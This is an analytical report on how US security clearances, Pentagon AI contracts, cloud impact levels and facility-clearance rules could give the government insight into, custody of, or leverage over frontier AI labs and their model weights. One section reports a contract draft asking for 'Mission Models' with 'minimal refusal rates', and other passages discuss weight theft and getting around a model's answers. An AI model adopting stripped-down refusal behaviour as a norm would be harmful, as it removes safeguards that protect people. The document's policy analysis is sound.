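# Security clearances, classified contracts and foreign-ownership rules as channels of state access to AI labs

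## What classified work is and what it could give a government

Classified work is work that a company can do only with access to government secrets. In the United States it usually starts with a contract. An agency wants a satellite or a piece of software, the job involves information that the government has marked as secret, and the company must accept security rules to take the job. Shipyards and universities have worked under such rules for decades. Developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of their day, are newer to them. In May 2026 the Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the administration has called the War Department since September 2025, announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, to run their AI on classified networks.

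The rules bring officials into regular contact with a company. Officials vet its managers, inspect its premises and approve the computers that will hold classified information. This contact matters more for an AI lab than for most companies, because the lab's most valuable asset is a computer file containing its model's weights.

### Model weights

The file holds the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, or train it further to change how it behaves. Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND (2024), a US research organisation, explained why a copy is valuable by comparing the cost of training a model with the cost of running one. They cited estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost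 less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and write. At that price, $78 million would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. A thief would also need the model's architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit, but might be able to infer it from the weights.

A copy also comes without the lab's controls. A company that serves its model over the internet can refuse requests, watch for abuse and cut off a customer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), stolen weights could circulate without any of these protections, and the thief would face none of the legal, commercial or reputational pressure that a developer faces. As of December 2025 there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights, but RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked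 permanently.

Banerjee argued in a forum post, *Dave Banerjee's Shortform*, that a thief would learn little about how to do AI research from a stolen model's weights alone, and would make little money by selling access to the model because the original developer has more chips and lower costs. Both points seem right for a commercial thief, but they matter less for a government that wants to use the model for cyber operations or intelligence analysis rather than sell access to it.

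The value of a copy also depends on which model it is. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed set of protections against the most capable state attackers, is based on the expectation that the value of frontier models will come increasingly from automating research inside the lab and less from serving customers. If so, a government that receives only the model sold to customers does not have the lab's most valuable one.

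### Levels of secrecy, and two kinds of clearance

American officials classify information by the harm its disclosure could reasonably be expected to do to national security. Disclosing Confidential information could cause "damage", Secret information "serious damage" and Top Secret information "exceptionally grave damage". At every level, the official who classifies the information must be able to identify or describe the harm. The *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), a federal regulation published in the government's online eCFR, makes these definitions binding on contractors. Some material carries restrictions beyond those of its level. Intelligence agencies put information about their sources and methods into compartments, and the Pentagon runs special access programs for secrets it thinks the ordinary levels do not protect well enough.

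A clearance makes someone eligible to see secrets up to a given level. To see any particular secret, the person must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need-to-know, meaning that someone who already holds the information has decided the person requires it for a particular classified task. An engineer with a Top Secret clearance therefore has no right to browse Top Secret files.

Both individuals and companies need clearances for classified work. A personnel clearance is the government's finding that an individual may have access to classified information, and a facility clearance is the same finding about a company as a legal entity. Despite its name, a facility clearance applies to the organisation, which needs separate approval to keep classified information in its buildings. A lab could therefore hold a facility clearance for years while its cleared staff did all their classified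 work at government sites.

In principle, both clearances only allow the company to see government secrets. Officials can see inside the company only through the conditions attached to the clearances.

Those conditions belong to the National Industrial Security Program, which an executive order set up to protect secrets in private hands. Five agencies run it, each for its own contractors and kinds of information:

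- the Department of Defense
- the Department of Energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for nuclear information
- the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, for intelligence sources and methods
- the Department of Homeland Security, for secrets that it shares with operators of critical infrastructure

A frontier lab is most likely to deal with the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which oversees cleared companies for the Pentagon and for other agencies that have signed agreements with it. The Information Security Oversight Office sits above all five, checks that agencies comply, and takes complaints from contractors. However, the Secretary of Defense or the deputy secretary can "carve out" a special access program from DCSA's oversight, so DCSA may have no part in overseeing a contractor's most sensitive work.

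### The Pentagon's cloud levels

Clearances cover companies and people, but a cloud service that stores military data needs its own authorisation. The Pentagon grades these services by Impact Level, a number that reflects how sensitive the data are and how much harm their loss or corruption would do. The Department of Defense's *Cloud Security Playbook* (2025) lists four levels: 2, 4, 5 and 6.

| Impact Level | What the service may hold |
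|---|---|
| 2 | Unclassified information that needs no special control, including public material |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information: not secret, but subject to legal limits on handling |
| 5 | Controlled information that needs more protection, and unclassified data from national security systems |
| 6 | Classified information up to Secret |

Level 6 differs in kind from the other levels. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA)'s *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) requires the whole infrastructure to be separate from the provider's other systems. Users reach it through the military's Secret network or other approved circuits. Only a provider under contract to a federal agency may offer a Level 6 service, although DISA expects the service to be an exact or close copy of the commercial one. When the equipment is in the provider's own buildings,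 DCSA clears the facilities and DISA authorises the service.

The May 2026 agreements also refer to a Level 7, which does not appear in DISA's guide. The guide leaves missions above Secret to other policies. The trade-press article *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (Breaking Defense, 2026) describes Level 7 as "a semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems. Level 6's requirements for providers are public in some detail, but there is no equivalent public text for Level 7.

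### Insight, custody and leverage

These arrangements can give a state three different things, and it is easy to run them together.

Insight is what officials learn about a lab, its models and its staff. For example, when federal investigators review a cleared company's security or vet someone who works there, the company must arrange for them to interview its employees in private during working hours. Under the eCFR text, the company must also hand over relevant personnel and security files on request.

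Custody here means having a usable copy of the weights or administrator control of the machines that hold them. DISA's rules allow a Level 6 service to run in a Pentagon data centre, managed by either the department or a contractor. If department staff administer the machines running a lab's model, the government has custody, even if the contract forbids copying the weights. Sending questions to a model on the lab's own servers does not give an official custody.

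Leverage is the power to make a lab act by granting, withholding or threatening something it needs. Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon in early 2026, reportedly over how the military was using the company's Claude models. Defence officials then moved to blacklist Anthropic as a "supply chain risk", a label they typically reserve for foreign adversaries, and the company sued, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*.

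A government can have insight, custody or leverage without having the other two. It might hold a copy of a model but know almost nothing about how the lab trained it, or have great power over a company whose weights it has never held. The later sections therefore discuss, for each channel, whether it gives insight, custody or leverage.

All of these channels are standing arrangements that the company has agreed to, even if reluctantly. Court orders, which compel a company whether or not it agrees, and covert intrusion, which happens without its knowledge, are separate subjects.

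### Whether a lab should count its own government as a threat

Security planners rank attackers by ability, and a lab's own government can rank near the top. The main adversary in the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a top-priority operation by one of the "world's most cyber-capable institutions", with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years to work and up to $1 billion to spend. American agencies fit that description at least as well as Chinese ones.

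Most of RAND's analysis of state attackers assumes a foreign country trying to steal weights in secret, but it also briefly addresses the home government. It warns that labs have a "significantly harder time" in countries whose intelligence services have used state power to run operations on their own soil. RAND doesn't name any such country, but the real cases in its catalogue of attack methods include American ones. US border officers detained a NASA employee returning from Chile and pressed him into letting them search his work phone. The CIA and German intelligence secretly bought the Swiss cipher-machine maker Crypto AG, and for decades had access to the secrets of dozens of countries that relied on it. Neither case involved an AI lab, and the Crypto AG operation targeted foreigners, but it shows that an intelligence service can gain access to a target's secrets by owning its supplier.

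A government may also seek access in order to use a model in ways that the developer forbids, since a lab's refusal matters much less once officials control a working copy. After the Anthropic dispute, The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* discussed what would lead a government to decide that a lab is too important to stay in private hands. Until then, the question had mostly come up among AI safety researchers and in classified policy discussions.

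Another reason for caution is that officials can lose what they hold, even when they mean well. RAND lists extra, less secure copies of sensitive data among the ways model weights can be stolen, and it counts several US intelligence agencies among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite spending heavily on security.

These rules can also be read more simply, as ordinary procurement rules. The NISPOM's stated policy is that contractors should give secrets protection equivalent to what the executive branch gives them. It covers every kind of contractor, including universities, and directs agencies to keep duplicate inspections to a minimum. A company that dislikes the terms can decline classified work. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon policy adviser now at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told DefenseScoop that the expansion of classified AI work was "necessary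 and, frankly, inevitable". Much of the work she had in mind was paperwork, such as printing briefing papers, filling in forms and formatting talking points.

Some security specialists go further and want labs closer to the state. An essay in the online defence journal War on the Rocks (2025) cited persistent Chinese efforts to steal from leading technology firms and compared the labs' security to Swiss cheese. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, argued that labs face threats from nation-states that no company can counter alone, and that they need classified threat intelligence and better vetting of staff. Several of them disclose that they work for firms that sell AI security services, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that developers lack the classified threat intelligence that governments have.

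The rules can give a government access to AI labs, even though the procurement reading is probably right about why they exist and nothing in their stated purpose suggests that anyone wrote them to provide such access. In a private interview about handling secrets, an employee can disclose whatever they choose, and an agency that administers a server for good security reasons still has administrative access to it. Counting one's own government among possible attackers means planning for what it could do with such access, and doesn't require evidence that it has tried.

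### What the public record contains

The rules and the names of the companies in the May 2026 agreements are public, but the documents that would show how the rules work in practice are largely secret. These include the contracts, the inspection reports and the security agreements with individual companies.

Little is public even about the announced agreements. Breaking Defense reported that the Pentagon did not say when the models would become available on classified networks or what, if anything, it was paying. A spokesperson said that some of the companies were already on contract while others were still settling terms. DefenseScoop could not establish which of the eight had full authorisation, and the Pentagon did not answer its questions.

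Agencies can also get access to a model before it is announced, or despite announcements that seem to rule it out. Breaking Defense noted reports in May 2026 that the National Security Agency, which conducts electronic espionage, was using Anthropic's Mythos model before its public release, while the administration was trying to ban the company from government work. If the reports are right, neither the list of companies with agreements nor the list of models on sale reliably shows which models agencies have.

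The absence of a known case of abuse is also weak evidence that none has occurred. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of top-tier state cyber operations they knew of had never become public. This is not evidence that American officials have misused a lab's weights. For most of the channels, the documents establish what officials may do and what a company must allow. They only occasionally show what has happened, usually because of a lawsuit or a leak.

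## What the Pentagon's contracts with AI labs provide

In September 2026 a lawsuit by The Intercept, an investigative news outlet, made some of the missing contracts public. The outlet had sued under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request federal records. It obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, on the Pentagon's agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes the documents. OpenAI is the only lab whose contract for classified networks is in the set, and The Intercept was still waiting for the equivalent documents from the other companies when it published.

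### The July 2025 prototype agreements

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), announced the four awards on 14 July 2025, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The labs would develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a multi-step task with little supervision. CDAO also wanted the companies to understand national security needs better.

The ceiling is a limit on spending, and the Pentagon committed far less than that to OpenAI. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, an entry in a commercial database of federal contracts, puts the initial commitment at $1,999,998. The total was still about $2 million in March 2026, or 1% of the ceiling, although the Pentagon had extended the agreement to June 2027. OpenAI raised $110 billion from investors in February 2026, so money from this agreement can have given officials very little leverage over it.

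All four deals are "other transaction agreements", a type of contract for research and prototypes that is exempt from many of the usual purchasing rules. Poulson explained in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that such agreements do not have to appear on USAspending.gov, the government's public spending site, because they fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation. For the same reason, readers can't assume that a redacted passage contains the standard federal wording.

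The parties described the work differently. OpenAI wrote in June 2025 that its contract would help with health care for service members, military purchasing data and cyber defence, and that every use had to comply with the company's usage policies. According to the contract papers, all four agreements are meant to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". Calibre Defence's *Defence AI Anthropic awarded DoD agreement for frontier AI* reports that Anthropic's agreement included prototypes that the company would fine-tune, or train further, on data the Pentagon supplied.

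### What the labs and the Pentagon tell each other

Each agreement has an "information sharing" provision. The Intercept quoted enough of it, and of related passages, to show what the labs agreed to provide:

- **Model performance:** briefings on how their frontier models perform, with case studies of current and likely future uses.
- **Forecasts of the technology:** "projections of future trends in frontier AI maturation".
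- **Risk forecasts:** scheduled exercises in which the labs predict the dangers that their own future products might pose.
- **Advice:** feedback on the Pentagon's strategies for adopting frontier AI.
- **Teaching and exercises:** seminars for military staff, and simulated scenarios in which the labs' engineers and policy experts take part alongside officials.

Google also agreed to brief the Pentagon on how adversaries of the United States use AI.

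Officials probably learn the most from the risk forecasts. The contracts justify these by stating that labs have "a clear vision of the next wave" of the technology, which could help the Pentagon understand "near-term frontier AI models or features" and avoid being surprised by them. The forecasts could give officials some idea of what a lab expects to build next, whereas an ordinary customer learns about a model when it goes on sale. However, none of the quoted text obliges a lab to disclose a particular unreleased model.

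In return, the labs may receive three kinds of sensitive information: test datasets for military uses of AI, briefings on the Pentagon's missions and the threats it faces, and its plans for adopting AI. The briefings are meant "to inform development / release of technologies", so an official could influence whether a lab publishes a model by briefing it about a threat before it decides, even though no quoted clause gives the Pentagon a veto.

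This kind of insight is limited because the lab decides what goes into the briefing. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that labs have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products. She said their forecasts so far had offered little evidence and had stressed risks that suited the companies. Officials can check some of what they hear, because the labs also agreed to give them access to their best language models. But no quoted clause lets officials examine a training run or read a lab's internal test results.

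The Intercept describes the briefings as covering "corporate inner workings", which seems too strong. The topics it lists are model performance, applications and technical trends, which reveal little about a lab's finances, staff or security. Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, told the outlet that the labs were "far more closely integrated" into the Pentagon's AI development than people had understood. That fairly describes how much contact the contracts create, but frequent contact doesn't give officials a right to inspect anything.

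The list above is also incomplete. Later versions of the agreements expanded what the Pentagon was buying, but the government redacted the descriptions of the additions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

### OpenAI's amendment of 27 February 2026

In January 2026 the Pentagon issued a memorandum calling for new AI contract terms that would permit "any lawful use" and set no usage-policy limits beyond those in statute, according to LexBlog's summary. OpenAI's June 2025 announcement had said that the company's own policies would govern use. Anthropic refused to extend its work to classified networks without contractual bans on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the talks collapsed. OpenAI signed its contract amendment on 27 February, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "definitely rushed".

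The amendment allows the military to use OpenAI's services across its classified networks. It also provides for company engineers to work inside the military and help government staff set up and use the system. They can work in "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American forces in a region or for a particular function.

Embedded engineers could learn about military uses that a lab otherwise can't see. The Intercept reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know whether the company's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed Iranian schoolchildren. The arrangement also gives officials regular contact with people who know the model well and can explain its weaknesses or how to get around an unhelpful answer. The public text leaves unclear what those engineers may tell the military or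 report back to OpenAI.

A section headed "System Oversight" might answer the second question, but the government redacted all of it. The heading could refer to OpenAI monitoring how the military uses its model, or to the Pentagon supervising the system and the company's staff. The Intercept found no such section in the papers it received on Google and xAI. That is weak evidence of a difference between the companies, because the government had not yet released Google's and xAI's contracts for classified networks.

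### The dispute over refusals

Commercial models refuse some requests. The consumer version of ChatGPT, for example, declined to help prioritise targets for drone strikes. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reported that one released document, labelled P00003, lists the testing and refinement of "OpenAI Mission Models" among the things OpenAI would deliver. The document defines these as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates".

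OpenAI denied ever agreeing to this wording. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the document appeared to be an earlier draft from the Pentagon, that OpenAI had rejected the language, and that the department had agreed to remove it. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

The government's account changed several times before it reached that position. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation. Days after that, the lawyer said the document was not the final version and promised to send the correct one but gave no date. The Intercept had asked only for final, executed contracts, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. The Intercept also has a page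 that OpenAI and the government both signed on 6 February, agreeing to a version numbered P00003.

OpenAI could still be right despite that signed page, because P00003 is an amendment number that a draft and a final text could both carry. Its denial is specific and would be easy to disprove if the executed contract came out, which makes it more credible. But both denials concern a particular phrase. The 27 February version still has a section on the testing and refinement of Mission Models, and the government redacted everything under that heading. OpenAI may have agreed to build a military version of its model under some other description.

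Khlaaf read "minimal refusal" as probably meaning a model with few or no safeguards. It could also mean, more narrowly, a model trained to answer military questions that the public version refuses, which would still let the lab block prohibited uses with separate software. Either way, the Pentagon was asking for a change to the model's behaviour, and at least at the drafting stage it listed that change among the things the company would have to deliver.

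### What OpenAI published itself

OpenAI published part of its contract the day after signing, in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The post lists three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. The quoted contract language allows the department to use the system "for all lawful purposes". It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons, but only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control.

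OpenAI says the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules as they exist today, so the limits would not loosen if the government later changed its policies. The published language only partly supports this. A sentence about testing gives the date of one Pentagon directive, on autonomy in weapons. But the contract also relies on an executive order and on "applicable DoD directives", and the published text has no wording that fixes these in their present form. Other clauses may fix them, but OpenAI has not quoted any.

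The post also describes practical safeguards:

| Safeguard | What OpenAI wrote | Support in the contract text made public |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud only | The models run in the cloud, not on "edge" devices such as those aboard a weapon | None quoted |
| Safety software | OpenAI runs and updates its own filters and keeps "full discretion" over them | None quoted; the "System Oversight" section is redacted |
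| Cleared engineers | OpenAI staff work alongside government users | The amendment provides for embedded engineers |
| Cleared safety researchers | They stay "in the loop" and help improve the system | None quoted |

If the second row is accurate, OpenAI has kept considerable control, because a company that updates the filters can tighten them. In its post, OpenAI claims this arrangement lets it "independently verify" that the military respects the red lines. OpenAI also wrote that it was not supplying models with the guardrails off and could end the contract if the government broke the terms. These statements are consistent with the released papers, but so far the evidence for them is mostly OpenAI's own account.

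### Intelligence agencies

On 2 March, after criticism, OpenAI added contract language against intentional domestic surveillance, including surveillance using personal data bought from commercial brokers. It also wrote that the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the services without a new agreement. OpenAI quoted the surveillance clauses but no clause about the intelligence agencies.

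In *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, Laperruque (2026) called the exclusion meaningful but asked how it would work. Intelligence staff serve on joint task forces with other military personnel, who might have access to the system. An agency could also ask another part of the Pentagon to run a task on its behalf. It is also unclear whether OpenAI regards the exclusion as permanent.

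OpenAI had a one-year, $3.5 million agreement with US Cyber Command, which conducts the military's cyber operations, for what HigherGov lists as "AI platform training". It began in October 2025, so it was in force when OpenAI made its statement about the NSA. Poulson found that almost nobody had noticed the agreement, although it had paid OpenAI more than the much-publicised prototype agreement. Cyber Command is a military command rather than an intelligence agency, so the deal does not contradict OpenAI's statement. But one officer has led both Cyber Command and the NSA at the same time, and excluding only the NSA still allows much related work. Poulson also reported that Anthropic had worked with the Central Intelligence Agency since at least late 2023. The Intercept's papers come from the Pentagon's prototype deals and their amendments, so they don't show what terms an intelligence agency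 gets.

### The agreements of 1 May 2026

The eight companies in the May announcement are OpenAI, Google, SpaceX (which merged with xAI earlier in 2026), three cloud providers (Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Oracle), Nvidia and Reflection. According to the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, they will "provide resources to deploy their capabilities" at Impact Levels 6 and 7 for "lawful operational use". This is a press release, so the contracts may be worded differently.

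It does fit the direction of the January memorandum. A lawful-use standard leaves the limits to legislation and, in practice, to the Pentagon's own lawyers unless a court overrules them. A company's usage policy would then matter only where the contract repeats it, as OpenAI says its contract does. It is not known whether the other seven companies negotiated similar exceptions. In a letter to the defence secretary on 6 July, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained that the Pentagon had given Congress no details beyond the lawful-use standard. She requested the full text of the contracts and asked whether the terms were identical for all eight companies and whether OpenAI's had changed since February. The next day her office announced that she had also urged the other seven companies to publish their contracts (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

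The eight companies supply different things, and SiliconANGLE (2026) found it unclear which products the contracts cover. DefenseScoop reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told CNBC the department had wanted proprietary models, open-source models and infrastructure companies. Nvidia makes chips and publishes its own language models. Reflection, a startup, plans to release open models but had not released any by the time of Warren's letter.

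Some of this work was under way by September. Michael said that about 90% of the classified work once done with Anthropic's models had moved to other suppliers (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Military users of Maven, a data-analysis and targeting system run by the software company Palantir, already had ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Versions of both had also joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, on 31 August. But that platform operates at Impact Level 5, which covers only unclassified data (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

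### Whether any clause hands over weights

None of the contract language that The Intercept or OpenAI has published transfers a lab's weights to the government. The labs promised "access" to their best models, which may mean only that officials can send questions to a server. OpenAI's cloud-only condition would keep copies of its models off weapons and other field devices, but it does not specify who administers the cloud.

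The prototypes are a possible exception. If a lab fine-tunes a model on military data, it could deliver either a working service or a file of weights, and the public text does not specify which. Anyone can download an open-source supplier's model if its weights are published, so the Pentagon could have full custody of such a model without any special clause. That would not give it a copy of GPT or Gemini.

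In OpenAI's February amendment, a clause transferring weights would most naturally appear in the deliverables, the section on Mission Models or the section headed "System Oversight". The government has redacted much of the deliverables and all of the other two sections. Warren's letter contains ten questions about the May agreements, but apart from the request for the full contracts, none would reveal who holds the weights.

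## How a company gets and keeps a facility clearance

OpenAI's February amendment provides for company engineers to work inside the military on classified networks. A contractor normally needs a facility clearance before its staff can see classified information. Section 117.9 of the NISPOM sets the conditions, and the current text is in eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*.

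### Finding a sponsor

A company must be sponsored for a clearance by a contracting agency or a company that already holds one; it cannot apply for itself. The sponsor can act as early as the bidding stage, but only if the company needs classified information to bid. According to DCSA's *Facility Clearance (FCL) Orientation Handbook* (2021), a contract that requires only background checks on staff does not qualify a company for sponsorship.

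Small companies find it hard to get sponsored for a clearance. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, interviewed contractors for its Pentagon-funded *Fast-Tracking Acquisition Security Transformation (FAST) Study Report* (2025). Some said that contracting officers were too busy to sponsor anyone or did not know how. Agencies also rarely issued the form that documents a company's need for access until they had awarded the contract. Newcomers therefore depend on large cleared contractors, which prefer partners that already have clearances. Smaller companies told MITRE that this dependence can give the larger company access to their proprietary information and intellectual property.

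Contractors have an interest in easier rules, and the complaints aren't specific to AI. A frontier lab that the Pentagon wants to work with should have little trouble finding an agency to sponsor it. An AI startup that can only be sponsored by a larger contractor is in a weaker position, because it would need to protect its intellectual property, including its model weights, from that contractor.

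One clearance is usually enough for several agencies, because they must normally accept each other's clearance decisions. Some companies don't realise this. One told MITRE that it had been through the process with an intelligence organisation and then went through the Pentagon's as well, because it did not recognise the term "facility clearance".

### The eligibility tests

To get a clearance, and later to keep it, a company must:

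- need classified information for a legitimate purpose of the US or a foreign government
- exist under US or recognised tribal law, and be located in the United States or its territories
- have a record of integrity and lawful conduct in business
- have cleared people in three named posts, and enough cleared staff to run its security programme
- not be under foreign ownership, control or influence to a degree that makes access contrary to the national interest
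- not pose "an unacceptable risk to national security interests", in the agency's judgement
- meet any other access requirements that the agency or the law imposes

Officials can check most of these requirements against documents, but the "unacceptable risk" test leaves them much more discretion. Section 117.9 does not define the phrase, list factors to weigh or limit the judgement to how well the company protects secrets. On the wording alone, an agency could therefore count a lab's refusal to support certain military uses as a risk.

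### The managers who need clearances

The first of the three posts is the senior management official, the employee with ultimate authority over the company's operations. This person must stay fully informed about the classified work and cannot delegate accountability for it. The facility security officer runs the security measures, and the insider threat program senior official runs a programme to detect employees who might misuse their access. One employee may hold more than one post. All three officials must normally be US citizens cleared to the same level as the company.

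The company must also list its other key management personnel. Under the eCFR definition, these include anyone who holds a majority interest in the company, or who can directly or indirectly influence its management or its classified work. Jones points out in *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a 2026 article on a recruitment site, that a silent investor with a veto on the board would qualify. For each person on the list, DCSA either requires a clearance or lets the company exclude them from classified information.

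According to DCSA's handbook, a corporation's board chair always needs a clearance, and so does the chief executive or president who runs the company day to day. Other directors, the treasurer and the vice presidents can usually do without one. The company makes a preliminary assessment of who needs a clearance, but the DCSA industrial security representative assigned to the case makes the final decision.

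A privately held corporation applying for a facility clearance submits its bylaws, stock ledger, board minutes and a chart of every parent, subsidiary and affiliate. These papers could show officials who really controls a private lab, which outsiders often can't establish, but they contain nothing about how the lab trains its models.

### What exclusion means for a founder or chief executive

To exclude someone, a company's board passes a formal resolution in wording that the NISPOM prescribes, and DCSA gets a copy. The board must affirm that the person will not need or have access to classified information, that the company can effectively keep such information from them, and that their position would not enable them to "adversely affect" how the company carries out classified contracts.

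The chief executive of a cleared company can't be permanently excluded from classified work, because the second affirmation would require the board to state that the chief executive lacks authority that comes with the job. A newly appointed chief executive, unlike the other two security officials, can be temporarily excluded while waiting for a clearance, provided that a cleared employee takes over the security duties.

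If a founder no longer manages the company but still owns most of the shares, the company must list the founder, and the board can pass the resolution only if DCSA accepts that the company can keep the founder from influencing classified work. If DCSA does not accept this and the founder can't get a clearance, the founder could give up some control, or the company could move the classified work into a separate entity or decline it.

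Exclusion also affects how a board supervises the company. An excluded director can still vote on budgets and strategy, but cleared colleagues are not allowed to tell that director what the classified work involves. A lab's board could therefore approve a military contract even though most of its members cannot find out how the military uses the model. This would matter most at a lab that relies on its board to enforce limits on how its models are used.

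### A worked example: the cleared subsidiary

A lab could train its models and hold the weights in a parent company, and set up a wholly owned subsidiary for government work. OpenAI appears to be set up this way, because the Pentagon's June 2025 contract announcement named OpenAI Public Sector LLC as the recipient of the award. That does not show whether either company has a clearance.

An agency sponsors the subsidiary, which appoints the three security officials from its own employees. DCSA assesses the parent and subsidiary separately, and its representative decides whether the parent needs a clearance too. If it doesn't, the parent's board passes a resolution excluding the parent, and the subsidiary formally acknowledges it.

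Even an excluded parent has to disclose a good deal. DCSA's *Small Business FCL Briefing* (2024) lists governance documents, the names and citizenship of key managers, ownership records such as a capitalisation table, and a form declaring the foreign interests of the whole group. The parent must also report later changes through the cleared company. Most other duties depend on DCSA's choice between excluding the parent and clearing it:

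| Matter | Parent excluded | Parent cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership and governance records | Must supply and update them | Must supply and update them |
| Chief executive and chair of the parent | Need no clearance | Need clearances |
| Security officer and insider-threat programme | Not required | Required |
| Level of the parent's clearance | None | At least as high as the subsidiary's |
| Private interviews with staff and requests for files | No duty under the NISPOM | Must cooperate |

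The middle column follows from the NISPOM's definition of a contractor as an entity that has a clearance. An excluded parent is not a contractor, so the rules on security programmes and cooperation with investigators do not bind it directly. The clearance does not oblige the parent to give officials its weights in either case, and unclassified weights on its commercial servers remain outside the rules for protecting classified information.

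The exclusion resolution does not fit an AI lab well, however, because the parent trains the model, writes the usage policy and supplies the updates. If the parent retrained the model to refuse more military requests, the subsidiary's classified work would change too. Officials might call this an adverse effect on classified contracts and insist on clearing the parent. DCSA's handbook describes how to exclude a parent but does not discuss one that supplies the essential part of the product. Such a disagreement is plausible, since the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about restrictions on use.

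The structure also limits what the lab can learn about its own model. If the subsidiary's staff discovered a dangerous failure while the model was working on classified material, they could not share the classified details with the parent's uncleared safety researchers, who may be the only people able to fix it. If the parent employed cleared safety researchers for such cases, it would normally need a facility clearance as well.

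### Supplying a model through a cleared company

A lab can also license its model to a cloud provider or software company that already has a clearance, as Anthropic did when Claude reached classified networks through Palantir and Amazon. The partner holds the classified contract and runs the model. As long as the lab's own staff never need classified information, the lab needs no clearance, so it does not have to send DCSA its stock ledger or have its chief executive vetted.

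A prime contractor needs a clearance at least as high as its subcontractors', even if only they will see classified information. The lab therefore can't avoid needing a clearance by winning the classified contract itself and leaving all the classified work to a cleared subcontractor.

Officials learn the least about a lab when it goes through a partner, but the lab gives up some control. The partner may hold a working copy of the weights. Because it depends on the government for its clearance and contracts, officials can put pressure on the lab by pushing the partner to change or drop the model. The lab may also know very little about how the military uses its product. And if the customer wants the lab's engineers to repair the model on the classified network, they will need clearances, so the lab will probably have to find a sponsor after all.

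### Numbers and waiting times

DCSA oversees more than 12,500 cleared facilities, according to *Industrial Security* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress. DCSA covers an estimated 90 to 95% of the federal government's classified contracts.

Jones collected application figures from DCSA's budget papers and newsletter. The agency issued 1,132 facility clearances in the 2025 fiscal year and had 247 cases pending, down from 307 and 482 in earlier years. It receives about 1,500 to 1,700 application packages a year and returns 67% of them because something is missing or incomplete. Typical faults are a poor ownership chart, vague answers about foreign contracts, or a list of managers that contradicts the company's bylaws. The 67% therefore mostly reflects bad paperwork and is weak evidence of how often DCSA turns a company down as a security risk.

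DCSA does not publish an average processing time. A company has 20 days from its welcome email to submit its documents, and 45 days to submit its managers' fingerprints and background-check forms. DCSA can grant an interim clearance while investigations continue. The separate approval for storing classified material on site can add to the wait. At a March 2026 meeting of NISPPAC, a committee of officials and contractors that advises on the industrial security program, an industry member said that accrediting facilities still took 12 to 18 months (NISPPAC 2026).

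Decisions can also vary by region. Contractors told MITRE that DCSA offices reached different outcomes on the same facts. At the NISPPAC meeting, a DCSA official acknowledged a list of inconsistencies and said the agency wanted a consistent process but would allow outcomes to differ based on risk. Two labs with similar structures might therefore get different answers about whether their parent companies need clearances. DCSA was also finishing a new edition of its handbook, so some of the 2021 guidance may change.

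### How a company loses its clearance

A facility clearance has no expiry date. DCSA can end it by termination or revocation, or restrict it by invalidation.

DCSA can administratively terminate a facility clearance when the company no longer needs classified information. The company may also request termination. If an agency is a lab's only classified customer, it can therefore cause the lab to lose its clearance by no longer giving it classified work, without accusing it of anything.

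Revocation requires a finding that the company is unable or unwilling to protect classified information, or unable to comply with the rules. After termination or revocation, the company must return its classified material or dispose of it as DCSA instructs. It keeps its unclassified weights, but if officials treated a model trained on classified information as classified, the company would have to give up that version.

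Invalidation leaves the clearance in place but bars the company from bidding on or winning new classified contracts. Work on existing contracts can continue only if the contracting agency agrees. Section 117.9 does not list grounds for invalidation, although GAO notes that certain weaknesses found in a security review can lead to it. This makes invalidation the easiest of these powers to use as leverage, because officials can threaten to cut off new classified contracts without first finding the company unfit to hold secrets.

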